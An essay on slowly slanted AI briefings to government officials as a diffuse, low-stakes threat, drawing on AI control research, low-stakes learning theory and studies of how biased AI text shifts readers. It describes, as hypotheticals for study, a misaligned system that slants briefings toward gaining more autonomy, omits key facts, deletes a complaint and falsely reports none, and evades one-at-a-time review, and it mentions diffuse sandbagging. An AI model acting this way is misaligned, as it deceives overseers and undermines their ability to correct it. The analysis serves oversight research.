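# Slowly Slanted AI Briefings as a Diffuse, Low-Stakes Threat

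## Why overseers depend on what AI systems tell them

A briefing is a short document that selects and summarises information for someone who must make a decision. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that writes hundreds of briefings for people in authority could slant each one slightly in the same direction, through what it puts first and what it leaves out, without writing a false sentence. No single briefing would look wrong, but over some months the readers' view of the world could shift in that direction.

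AI safety researchers call failures like this diffuse because serious harm takes many actions and each action is only weak evidence of bad intent. Their general remedies are to judge many outputs together and to rely less on a system as evidence against it builds up. Both remedies depend on human judgment, but when the outputs are briefings, the people judging them may also be the readers, and part of what they know about the system comes from the system itself. It is unclear whether the remedies still work in that case.

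An overseer is a person who reads an AI system's briefings and decides how to use the system, when to correct it and how far to trust it. A reviewer is a person or another AI system that rates briefings for slant. In a small office, one official may do both jobs.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. Training can cause this by leaving a system with tendencies that no one chose or has noticed. AI control is the branch of safety work that tries to keep a system safe to use even if it may be misaligned, mostly by limiting what the system can do and checking what it has done. Engineers can do this work without knowing whether the system is trustworthy, but they need a reliable way to find out how it behaves.

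### The circularity

Overseers can find out how an AI system behaves by testing it or by comparing its summaries with the source documents. Both take time, and overseers usually have an AI system summarise things because they are short of time. So they read the summaries instead. If the system they are overseeing writes those summaries, they are judging it partly by information that it selected and condensed.

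Suppose an official receives a one-page note on how a new AI tool for sorting visa applications performed in the spring. The note accurately reports the number of applications, a shorter queue and two errors, which staff corrected. The full file also contains a caseworker's complaint about an odd run of refusals for applicants from one country. The note leaves this out, as a one-page note must leave out most things, and the official extends the tool's use for another year. The official could have caught the omission only by reading the file, which the note was meant to make unnecessary.

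Decision-makers relied on other people's reports long before computers. In 2026, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin published *AI and Expertise* in *Studies in Intelligence*, the journal of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *AI and Expertise* defines intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over "their senses and sense-making" to a service that can be where they cannot. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot look at an enemy's missiles in person. Ministers likewise read papers from the departments whose budgets they set, and those departments have an interest in what they tell the ministers.

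AI seems to add more than speed here. A human staff has many writers who lean in different directions and correct one another in meetings, so some of their leanings cancel out. If one AI system drafts everything, there is no such reason to expect its leanings to cancel. AI also lengthens the chain of delegation. On Martin's definition, the policymaker delegates sense-making to the analyst, and an analyst who works from AI summaries delegates some of it again, possibly without the policymaker knowing.

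Briefings can also become slanted without a misaligned AI system. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by Justin K. Edmondson in the same journal, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, says these pressures are structural, not intentional, and "rarely manifest as immediate error". The essay discusses digital working environments in general and does not measure AI briefings. But if he is right that the pressures rarely cause immediate errors, an organisation that watches only for mistakes would miss this sort of change, whatever its cause.

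Overseers never rely entirely on AI systems for the evidence they use to check those systems. They also read newspapers, talk to colleagues, and eventually see the results of their decisions. How much the circularity matters in practice depends on how much of their evidence passes through AI systems.

### What AI systems already write for governments

The best-known case comes from the CIA. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, stating that the report was written with no human involvement and suggesting that it might be the first of its kind.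 Neither article gives the report's subject or readers. The disclosure therefore shows that the agency has used AI to generate a report at least once, but not much about how far anyone relied on it.

It was probably not the first such document in US intelligence either. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, described AI-generated products as so routine that the agency had made a standard label for them. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label marks a product that "has not been touched by human hands", and Whitworth named the President among the people who ought to know this. This is stronger evidence of dependence than a single CIA report, because it concerns a regular flow of products and senior readers. The label is useful, but a reader who knows that a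 machine wrote an assessment still does not know what the machine left out.

According to *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, a June 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The piece also describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform on which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) summarize large volumes of public material and answer analysts' questions about it. With OSIRIS, people still write the final assessment, but they start from material that a model selected.

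Ellis also announced plans to put AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms. Semafor reported that all the platforms would have them within two years, while Defense One reported only "in coming years." Within a decade, officers are to manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Ellis said that the coworkers "won't do the thinking" for analysts, but in the same sentence he said that they would help draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment and quite possibly the only part a busy reader takes in. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts.

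The planned assistants would also do some of the checking. Ellis spoke of comparing drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, its professional rules for sourcing and argument. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a report by Politico, lists verifying findings among the assistants' tasks. If the same model, or a closely related one, both drafts and verifies, the check may well miss a slant in the draft. Ellis stressed that people would still make the important decisions, but that leaves open what they will have read before deciding.

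The agency's leaders want to move fast. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach". Some of the pressure comes from within the profession. *Software-Defined Intelligence* (William Schlickenmaier, 2026), another article in the agency's journal, warned that without change the US intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they knew it. Taking risks and correcting course is a reasonable policy when failures are easy to see, but a weaker one when the failure is a gradual slant in the information the agency would use to notice that it had gone off course. The methods for checking AI output are also new. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled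 insights. The piece also lists two open questions: how much confidence such insights deserve, and how to tell an AI system's synthesis from a person's judgement.

The British government offers a civilian comparison. Its business department built a tool called Redbox, and the tool's official record, the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, lists summarising long policy documents, reports or briefings as a suitable use. An official who uses it on a briefing reads a selection of material that the briefing's writer had already selected. The record requires a person in the loop for any decision and rules out critical applications where errors could have severe consequences. By February 2026 the department had moved to a successor, DBT Assist. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), this includes a "Submissions Checker" for quality assurance,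 so software now does some of the checking in Whitehall too.

For a review of the water sector, officials used another British tool, Consult, to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the government's figures of about two hours of processing, at a cost of £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. Had the experts tried to read every response, they would have had less than two seconds for each. Presumably they looked at a sample or at the themes, and either can be a sensible way to check a classification. But anyone who read only the themes depended on the tool to know what the respondents had written.

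Slanted AI briefings can reach ministers who don't use AI systems themselves. In answer to a freedom of information request, the government disclosed that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. But Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) also reports a spokesperson saying that the government uses a range of AI tools "to support the work that they direct".

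It is hard to say how much of that work consists of briefings. In the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, 27 per cent of respondents across Whitehall thought that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, as did 50 per cent at the Treasury and 48 per cent at the Foreign Office. These figures, reported second-hand in Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, are based on officials' own estimates and don't separate time saved on papers for ministers from time saved on other work.

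Ireland has set stricter limits. Under the finance department's interim strategy, AI should serve only as an aid and should not generate ministerial speeches or memos for Government, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). The health department's default is to bar generative AI from official work unless there is an approved business case. Other departments are less strict. The transport department permits AI first drafts of some official documents, provided that staff review, edit and approve the final version, and the enterprise department's list of general uses includes research, initial drafts and "supporting decision making". In August 2026, departments were still telling the press that staff may not use AI to generate answers to journalists or to TDs (members of the lower house of parliament), according to Hosford's *Government departments deny using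 AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026).

These rules are only indirect evidence of what officials do, and they concentrate on the finished text. Much of the selection of what to include happens earlier, during research and first drafting, where several of the Irish departments allow AI. An official who edits a first draft carefully is much more likely to catch a wrong figure than to notice that the draft left out a relevant report.

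### A minister's office with 2,000 briefings

An invented case lets us put numbers on the problem. It goes a step beyond the deployments above because the same office reads the briefings and has power over the system.

An AI system writes 40 briefings a week for a minister's office, or eight every working day. The minister and a few senior officials read them. They are also the system's overseers, who decide how much autonomy it gets, such as whether it may search departmental databases without asking or send out a briefing before an official has approved it. They have other sources of information, but nobody in the office has time to read the documents behind eight briefings a day.

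Most of the briefings cover subjects that seem unrelated to AI, such as hospital waiting lists, a rail dispute or a late procurement. But many of these subjects touch on how much work a government should leave to automated systems, and a briefing can nudge its reader either way. For example, a briefing on a backlog of benefit appeals might open with an estimate that automatic sorting would clear the backlog by the summer, and mention lower down that an automated letter once went to the wrong claimant. It might also present them in the opposite order. Both versions contain the same facts, and an honest official could have written either.

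A reviewer reads each briefing and marks it "for" if it leans towards giving the system more autonomy, and "against" if it leans the other way. Having only two marks is a simplification, since many real briefings would lean in neither direction. By assumption, honest briefings lean "for" half the time, so an honest system would get about 20 "for" marks in an average week and about 1,000 in a year. The reviewer can't tell from a single "for" mark whether the system is honest, because an honest system gets that mark half the time.

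The figure of one half is an unmeasured assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. The real share would vary with events. For example, in a month when automated services happened to do well, an honest writer ought to produce more briefings that lean "for". The example also assumes that the reviewer means the same thing by "for" in December as in January, though reading some 2,000 of the system's briefings in between could change that.

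## Concentrated and diffuse failures, and what "low stakes" means

One slightly slanted briefing does almost no harm, and a reviewer who reads it learns almost nothing about the system that wrote it. A failure can have one of these properties without the other, so it helps to ask, for any serious failure of an AI system, how many actions the harm requires and how strongly one of those actions, when examined, indicates bad intent.

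### Counting actions and weighing evidence

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper, written mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Part of the argument is meant to show that the agent could not take Z bad actions before its developers reset it. Z might be 1 for a system that controls the gates of a dam, and several hundred for a system that could do harm only by changing a minister's mind through routine briefings.

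An action is strong evidence of bad intent if a system with bad intent is much more likely to take it than an honest system is, and weak evidence if both are about equally likely to take it. "Bad intent" here means only that the system's behaviour consistently serves some end its developers did not choose. An action can be hard to notice and still be strong evidence once someone examines it. For example, it might take months for anyone to discover that a system had deleted the log of its own activity, but whoever found the gap would have good reason to be suspicious.

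A concentrated failure is serious harm from one or a few actions, which usually look incriminating on inspection. A diffuse failure needs many actions, none of which proves much on its own. The wording comes from a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, which divides failures into "concentrated" and "non-concentrated" by the number of actions they need. Developers use similar terms. In a risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "targeted sabotage" of safety research separately from "diffuse sandbagging" on that research, in which a system does the work less well than it could.

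### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a simplified version of the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that we care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Whether the stakes are low depends on the situation rather than the system. The same system might write routine summaries, where one bad summary hardly matters, and evacuation advice, where one bad sentence could kill people.

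Christiano wanted to separate two problems. One is to find a good training objective, the measure that decides which outputs training rewards. The other is to make sure that the system still behaves well in situations unlike those in its training, which is hard because developers can't anticipate and test every situation. In a low-stakes setting, they can correct failures after they happen. If a rail strike or a change of government brings in unfamiliar material, the system may write poor briefings for a while. Its developers then train it on the briefings it wrote, and it improves before the poor ones have done much damage. That leaves mostly the problem of finding a good objective.

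Christiano also gives a formal version. The system makes T decisions one after another, which here means that it writes T briefings. At decision number t, imagine that people step in and choose the output y, and that the system then behaves perfectly at every later decision. U_t(y) is the expected value of everything that follows. Two further quantities describe how much can go wrong:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is an upper limit on what one decision can cost. At every step, the difference in U_t between any two possible outputs is at most ρ. Since U_t includes all later consequences, a briefing that led to a bad law three years on would cost whatever the law cost.
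- k is the latency, or how long it takes before the system can learn from what it did. It is a number of decisions: the developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. In an office that receives 40 briefings a week from a system retrained weekly, k is about 40.

The goal is for the total value to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved over the same T decisions, where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and the bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions only double the permitted gap, so the permitted gap per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs.

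Learning theorists call this kind of gap regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference between the total reward a learner can expect and the total a mentor could expect from the same starting point. A "no-regret" method is one whose average regret per step goes to zero. The name is a little misleading, since total regret can still grow forever.

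It may seem odd that training on one decision at a time can control the total. Christiano's argument works by swapping decisions one by one. Take three briefings, and start with an imaginary run in which an aligned system writes all three. Replace the first with the one that the real system wrote, then the second, then the third. After three swaps the imaginary run has become the real one, so the total loss is the sum of the three changes. For T decisions, if y_t is the real system's output and a_t is the aligned system's,

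total loss = the sum, for t from 1 to T, of [U_t(a_t) − U_t(y_t)].

Each term is the loss from a single decision. If the training objective measured U_t correctly, training the system to do better on each decision would also reduce the total loss, so retraining on real decisions would be enough.

The √T comes from the theory of online learning, which deals with systems that learn while in use. Gradient descent, the usual training method for AI models, makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error. This method has a guarantee of this form if the error is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in). The error of a neural network isn't convex, and Christiano doesn't claim a proof for that case, but he expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent can't find the best possible model, this should hold back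 the aligned system in the comparison as well as the real one. He also concedes that nobody can compute U_t exactly, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

The minister's office shows how much the latency matters. If every briefing did as much harm as possible, the total loss would be ρT. Dividing the bound by this worst case gives k/√T, if the fixed multiple happens to be 1:

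| How often the developers retrain the system | k | One year (T = 2,000) | Ten years (T = 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every briefing | 1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Every working day | 8 | 18% | 6% |
| Every week | 40 | 89% | 28% |
| Every four weeks | 160 | over 100% | over 100% |

With retraining every four weeks, the bound guarantees nothing even after ten years, because it allows a loss larger than the worst possible one. A real system might do far better than its bound, and the true multiple could be above or below 1. But "low stakes" clearly requires both small decisions and someone correcting the system often relative to how much it writes.

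The argument also depends on later good behaviour being able to make up for any mistake. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, openly or not, because its methods work by trying everything. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which can find out only by taking the risk. They propose letting the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

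Christiano's answer is ρ. If no single decision can do much harm, a learner can get some of them wrong without serious consequences. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, assuming bounded payoffs is enough. In the simplest of these problems, one choice doesn't change the next situation, so limiting the payoff limits all the consequences. Briefings are different because they change the reader. Suppose a year of slanted briefings has half persuaded a minister to sign a contract the government can't get out of. The briefing that finally persuades her may do far more harm than the ones before it, although it looks just like them. For the setting to count as low-stakes, ρ has to limit the harm from that briefing too.

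### "A thousand tiny pieces"

Decisions that are individually low-stakes can add up to high stakes in total. If each briefing could destroy at most a thousandth of everything at stake, a thousand uncorrected briefings could in principle destroy all of it. The bound rules this out only if training keeps correcting the system.

Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change to its infrastructure or government had to happen in small steps over thousands of days. An AI system in that world could not take over suddenly. But he warned that things could still get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces" if people could not understand what the system was doing. The safeguards would not help much if the people running them approved every step.

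Slanted briefings differ slightly from Christiano's example, in which people can't understand the pieces. A minister can understand a briefing on benefit appeals, but she can't tell whether it belongs to a pattern. In both cases, the people who score the system's outputs give harmful and harmless ones the same score, so retraining can't correct the harmful ones.

Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound for errors that remain after training, making it O(ρk√T + ρε′T). Here ε′ (epsilon prime) is the largest share of cases in which the system still makes mistakes once training has worked as intended. More retraining with the same objective would not remove these errors, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each one does as much harm as possible. Unlike Christiano's term, the new one grows in direct proportion to T. If ε′ is 5 per cent, then for the office with daily retraining,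 the share from Christiano's term falls from 18 per cent after one year to 6 per cent after ten, but the remaining errors add 5 percentage points in both cases.

An objective can also be accurate and still leave too much open. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up from the AI Security Institute, deals with tasks that have many acceptable answers, where a misaligned system can use its freedom to choose among them to pursue some other aim across many requests. In the post's example, a system advises researchers on which experiments to do first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Summarising allows the same kind of freedom. If the objective rewards accuracy and brevity, the two versions of the benefit-appeals briefing get the same score, and the system can choose the same sort of opening every time.

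One reply to *Unexploitable search* argues that comparing outputs side by side would catch this. Judges would prefer advice that mentioned the overlooked problem to advice that didn't, provided they could recognise the problem when they saw it, and the system that left it out would score lower in training. This is a good answer when one output is simply better than the other, but it helps less with one-page notes. A note that includes the caseworker's complaint about visa refusals must drop something else, and a judge who hasn't read the file may reasonably prefer the note without the complaint.

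Buhl and colleagues recognise that, in their own setting too, subtly misleading but technically true statements spread over a long period could defeat their argument. Part of their answer is to reset the agent and its data centre after each piece of work, so that bad actions can't build up from one piece to the next. An office can also reset its AI system, but the minister will still remember earlier briefings.

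All of this assumes that the people giving feedback still judge as they did at the start, which may not be true if they also read the briefings.

### Reviewing one action at a time

The natural way to check an AI system is to review its actions one at a time and stop any that look suspicious. This works well for concentrated failures. If the harm requires a single large payment to a stranger's account, a clerk who holds that payment back prevents all of it. The payment is also good evidence about the system, so the clerk knows to check the rest of its work. The hard part is finding the payment among thousands of ordinary ones before it goes through.

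None of these advantages holds against a diffuse failure. A reviewer who sends back one slanted briefing out of 2,000 prevents very little of the harm. More often, the reviewer will have no reason to send a slanted briefing back, since an honest official could have written it. Being stricter does not help. If the reviewer in the minister's office rejected every briefing that leaned "for", an honest system would lose about 20 of its 40 weekly briefings. The office would soon drop the rule, or the system would learn to write briefings that lean the other way.

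Financial auditors face a similar difficulty. A company's accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and a range of answers may be reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports losses of between £4 million and £6 million, with £5 million as the best estimate, and the company reports £4.2 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of US public companies, an auditor would not ordinarily count the difference as a misstatement. But if each estimate is reasonable on its own and all of them differ from the best estimate in the direction that raises profits, the auditor should consider whether the managers are biased.

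The auditor can do this because there is a best-supported figure to compare each estimate with. Briefings have no such figure. A reviewer can say that a note on hospital waiting lists might have opened differently, but can't measure how far it was from the right opening. Even so, a check that every briefing passes individually may reveal a slant when applied to all of them together.

### Four cases

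The number of actions and the strength of the evidence can combine in four ways.

| | One action is strong evidence | One action is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm needs few actions** | A system deletes a complaint from a file and reports that there were none | A crisis briefing leaves out a condition in an engineers' forecast |
| **Harm needs many actions** | A system takes 50p from each of thousands of expense claims | A system's routine briefings lean slightly in one direction |

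The deleted complaint is an ordinary concentrated failure. Suppose that the AI system had access to the visa unit's files, deleted the caseworker's complaint and told the official that nobody had complained. The official would extend the tool's use, and applicants might suffer for a year because of one deletion. A software fault would not usually delete the one document that mattered and also produce a false report that nobody had complained. Requiring a person to approve deletions would prevent the harm, and the request for approval would itself be a warning.

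With the expense claims, no single action matters much. The harm comes from thousands of small diversions to an account that no official opened. Christiano would count this as low-stakes, because his definition concerns how much harm a single decision can do, not how suspicious it looks. Yet checking single claims works very well. If the system took money from one claim in 20, an auditor who checked 60 claims at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding no bad ones (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times), and one bad claim would be enough to justify suspending the system. So a harm that needs many actions can still be caught by checking them one at a time, unless each action also proves very little.

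A single sentence in a crisis briefing can be dangerous. Suppose heavy rain is filling a reservoir above a town, and a minister has an hour to decide whether to evacuate. The engineers' note says that the dam should hold if the rain eases by midnight. The AI system's briefing says, "Engineers expect the dam to hold." The minister leaves people in their homes, and the rain continues past midnight. One omission was enough to put the town at risk, so the situation was not low-stakes. But the sentence is weak evidence about the system, because a tired and honest official could easily have left out the same condition.

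Inquiries have run into this difficulty with human authors. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes of an order (PBS, 2004). The claim concerned only battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not make this clear. Lord Butler, who led an official review of the intelligence, found that the dossier should not have included the claim without saying what it was believed to refer to. According to The Independent, he also noted suspicions that it was included because it was eye-catching. But Salon (2004) reported that he had no evidence of deliberate distortion. The government, which had an interest in the matter, told the House of Commons that the review supported an earlier finding of good faith (Hansard, 2004).

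The parallel isn't exact, because the dossier made many other claims and nobody can say how much this one affected the decision to go to war. But the case does show that an official review can establish that a sentence misled people and still find no evidence that anyone meant it to. Neither of the general remedies for diffuse failures would help much with the dam, because there is only one sentence to judge and the town would flood before anyone relied less on the system. The better precaution is for someone to compare the briefing with the engineers' note before the minister acts, however trustworthy the system seems.

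The routine briefings that lean slightly one way are fully diffuse failures, because each does little harm, like a single expense claim, and provides only weak evidence of a problem, like the crisis sentence. Suppose an official asks why the briefing on benefit appeals opened with the case for automatic sorting. A good answer is that the backlog was the most urgent part of the story. The official could ask about the rail dispute or the late procurement and get an equally good answer each time, even if the system would have found another reason to put automation first if that one had not been available.

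## What makes a briefing slanted, and how far slant moves readers

Slant is a consistent lean in one direction across a set of briefings, relative to a stated baseline, even if every sentence is true. A lean in a single briefing doesn't count as slant on its own, because it can have a good reason, as it did in the briefing on benefit appeals if the backlog really was the most urgent part of the story.

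### One set of facts, two briefings

Suppose four hospitals try out an automated system for booking appointments. A short briefing on the trial might read:

> Automated booking cut missed appointments by more than a fifth in a three-month trial at four hospitals, from 9 per cent to 7 per cent. Analysts think the system probably caused most of the fall, although fewer people miss appointments in spring, when the trial took place. The system booked 31 of its 12,000 patients into the wrong clinic. Staff rebooked them all within a week.

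The same file could also produce this:

> An automated booking system put 31 patients into the wrong clinic during a three-month trial at four hospitals, and staff needed up to a week to rebook them. Of the system's 12,000 patients, 7 per cent missed their appointments, compared with 9 per cent before. The trial took place in spring, when fewer people miss appointments anyway, so analysts can say only that the system probably caused most of the fall.

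Both briefings contain the same facts, but a minister who read the favourable one might well extend the trial, while one who read the critical one might ask what went wrong. The briefings differ in *order*, since the favourable one opens with the fall in missed appointments and the critical one with the mistakes. They also differ in *emphasis*, since the favourable one covers the spring effect in half a sentence and the critical one begins its conclusion with it.

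*Framing* is the choice of how to describe a fact. A fall from 9 per cent to 7 per cent can be described as a fall of more than a fifth or of two percentage points. Thirty-one patients out of 12,000 can be described as "31 patients", which sounds like a lot of people, or as about one in 390. *Stated confidence* works similarly. The analysts hold the same view in both briefings, but "probably" sounds encouraging after "analysts think" and grudging after "can say only".

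Slant can also enter before the writing starts. *Omission* means leaving out a fact that would have changed the reader's impression, such as the caseworker's complaint about visa refusals. *Selection* means choosing which subjects get a briefing at all. For example, a system could write a fair briefing about every automated service that does well, but about only half of those that do badly. The set would be slanted even if a reviewer could find no fault with any of the briefings.

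Researchers use the word "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as "lying with truth," in which someone selects and arranges accurate statements so that the audience draws a false conclusion. Unlike paltering, slant doesn't require a person who means to mislead, but it does have to be consistent.

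### Error, flattery, argument and honest advice

A little notation helps to separate slant from things that resemble it. Suppose a reviewer could give each briefing a score x for how far it leans towards giving the system more autonomy, and let b be the score that the baseline would give a briefing on the same subject. (How anyone might produce such scores is a separate problem.) Then, for a set of briefings,

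slant = the average of (x − b) over all the briefings in the set.

Random errors largely disappear from this average, while a slant stays the same size however many briefings the reviewer adds. A careless writer might overstate a success on Monday and a failure on Tuesday, and both briefings would mislead their readers, but over a year the errors would roughly cancel.

Honest advice can lean heavily to one side and change minds. In a good year for automated services, a fair writer's briefings will move with the baseline, so x − b will stay near zero. The minister may end the year much keener on automation than she began it, and she may be right. So a reviewer can't conclude that briefings are slanted just because they changed a reader's mind. A better test is whether the briefings would have leaned the other way if the evidence had.

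Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, slants a briefing toward the reader's existing views. A flattering system would give an enthusiast reasons to automate and a sceptic reasons to hold back. These slants would cancel out across many offices, but in an office with one minister they would all favour her views, and a reviewer would see an ordinary slant. The office might be able to tell the two apart when a minister with different views arrived, because flattering briefings would shift toward the new minister's views.

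An openly one-sided argument, such as a supplier's sales pitch, may lean much further than any briefing, but its readers know whose case they are hearing and can ask for the other side. Readers take a briefing to be a fair summary, so they don't adjust for any slant.

### Choosing a baseline

Slant has to be measured against a baseline, and the obvious one is the file each briefing summarises. If three-quarters of the reports on a new tool are favourable, a summary should leave roughly that impression. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, suggest a similar check for online shops, in which software could flag an AI summary of customer reviews when it departs from the spread of ratings. But a file can be lopsided too, for instance if staff report faults more readily than successes. An office could instead compare the briefing with what a well-informed writer with no stake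 in the outcome would write from the same file, though it would have to find such a writer and agree that the writer was neutral.

Equal space for both sides is often a bad baseline for judging slant. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries of social media discussions led readers to think that polarised threads were balanced. Similarly, a briefing that gave one paragraph to 40 good reports and another to two bad ones would look even-handed but make the tool seem much worse than the full file does.

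Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same briefings if they use different baselines. Writing the baselines down at least shows them what they disagree about, and gives them something to return to if their sense of what is neutral shifts later.

### Slant without intent

A model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 10,000 AI-generated product descriptions on eBay, which found gender bias. Presumably nobody at eBay asked for stereotypes, and the model picked them up in training. A model trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about technology might likewise lean towards automation.

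An operator's instructions can also cause slant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot that discussed decisions with people. The ordinary version had instructions that imitated a consumer product such as ChatGPT, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. The other version was also told to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning", and the share rose to 77 per cent. A department could cause similar slant by accident. If it told its system to keep briefings positive and focused on solutions, the briefings would leave out many problems, and the person who wrote the instruction might never realise it was the cause.

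The 62 per cent figure is notable because nobody had asked for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found a similar average level of one-sidedness. One possible cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This can't be the full explanation, though, because participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

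An accidental slant would mislead a minister as much as a deliberate one. The cause matters mainly for deciding how to respond. If the cause is a bad instruction, for example, the office can rewrite it in an afternoon.

### Readers shift without noticing

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University ran two of the largest experiments on hidden bias in AI text. The experiments had 2,582 participants in all, and *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on public questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote without help, and others saw suggested sentence completions from an AI assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. For example, a participant who typed "In my view," might see a completion arguing that the death penalty violates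 the US Constitution.

Afterwards, the participants gave their own opinions on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The shift also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions, so it can't have come only from a wish to stand by what they had written.

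Most participants did not realise that anything had happened. About three-quarters of those with an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. Warning participants before or after the task made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The team had found a similar effect in an earlier experiment. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes how Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 participants to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. The agreement between the two experiments strengthens the evidence, but Naaman worked on both, and a replication by people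 with no connection to the group would count for more.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the preprint of the Williams-Ceci study, reports that the same suggestions had less influence when participants read them as fixed text. A minister reads a briefing as fixed text, so half a point is probably too high an estimate for her. That estimate may be closer for the official who drafts the briefing with an AI assistant. Several Irish departments allow AI in first drafts, so a slant could change the drafter's opinion before the briefing reaches the minister. She would then hear the slanted view again from a colleague who sincerely believed it.

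### The advantage of the first summary

Wang and colleagues studied people who read AI summaries, which is closer to a minister's situation. They asked 278 adults in the United States to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy something: a camera, a dog lead, a baby-changing table or some bin bags. Each participant rated all four products three times, first after the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, gave a second rating, read four actual reviews and gave a third. The other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers reversed the judgments in Amazon's real AI summaries, so that each product had a favourable and an unfavourable version.

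On average, a summary moved people's attitude to a product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction, on a five-point scale. The average hides a lot of variation. The researchers' statistical model implies these shifts for a product with a typical prior rating:

| | Participants read the summary before the reviews | Participants read the summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
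| Favourable summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

An unfavourable summary that came first had about ten times the effect of a favourable one that came last. Part of the gap between good and bad news may arise because people who had just read a seller's description already liked the product, which would leave their ratings little room to rise. But if the gap is real, a briefing slanted towards automation might sway readers more with bad news about services run by people than with good news about automated ones.

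The reviews strongly influenced participants who read them, including when they contradicted an earlier summary. This is encouraging because it suggests that reading the source documents can undo a misleading first impression. But nobody in the minister's office has time for the source documents, so the minister reads the briefing first and often reads nothing else on the subject.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary more helpful than the reviews in only about 16 per cent of cases, yet the summary had the larger effect on their rating in about 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that advising such people to be more sceptical of AI might not help, since they were sceptical already. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so it deserves a bit less weight than the rest.

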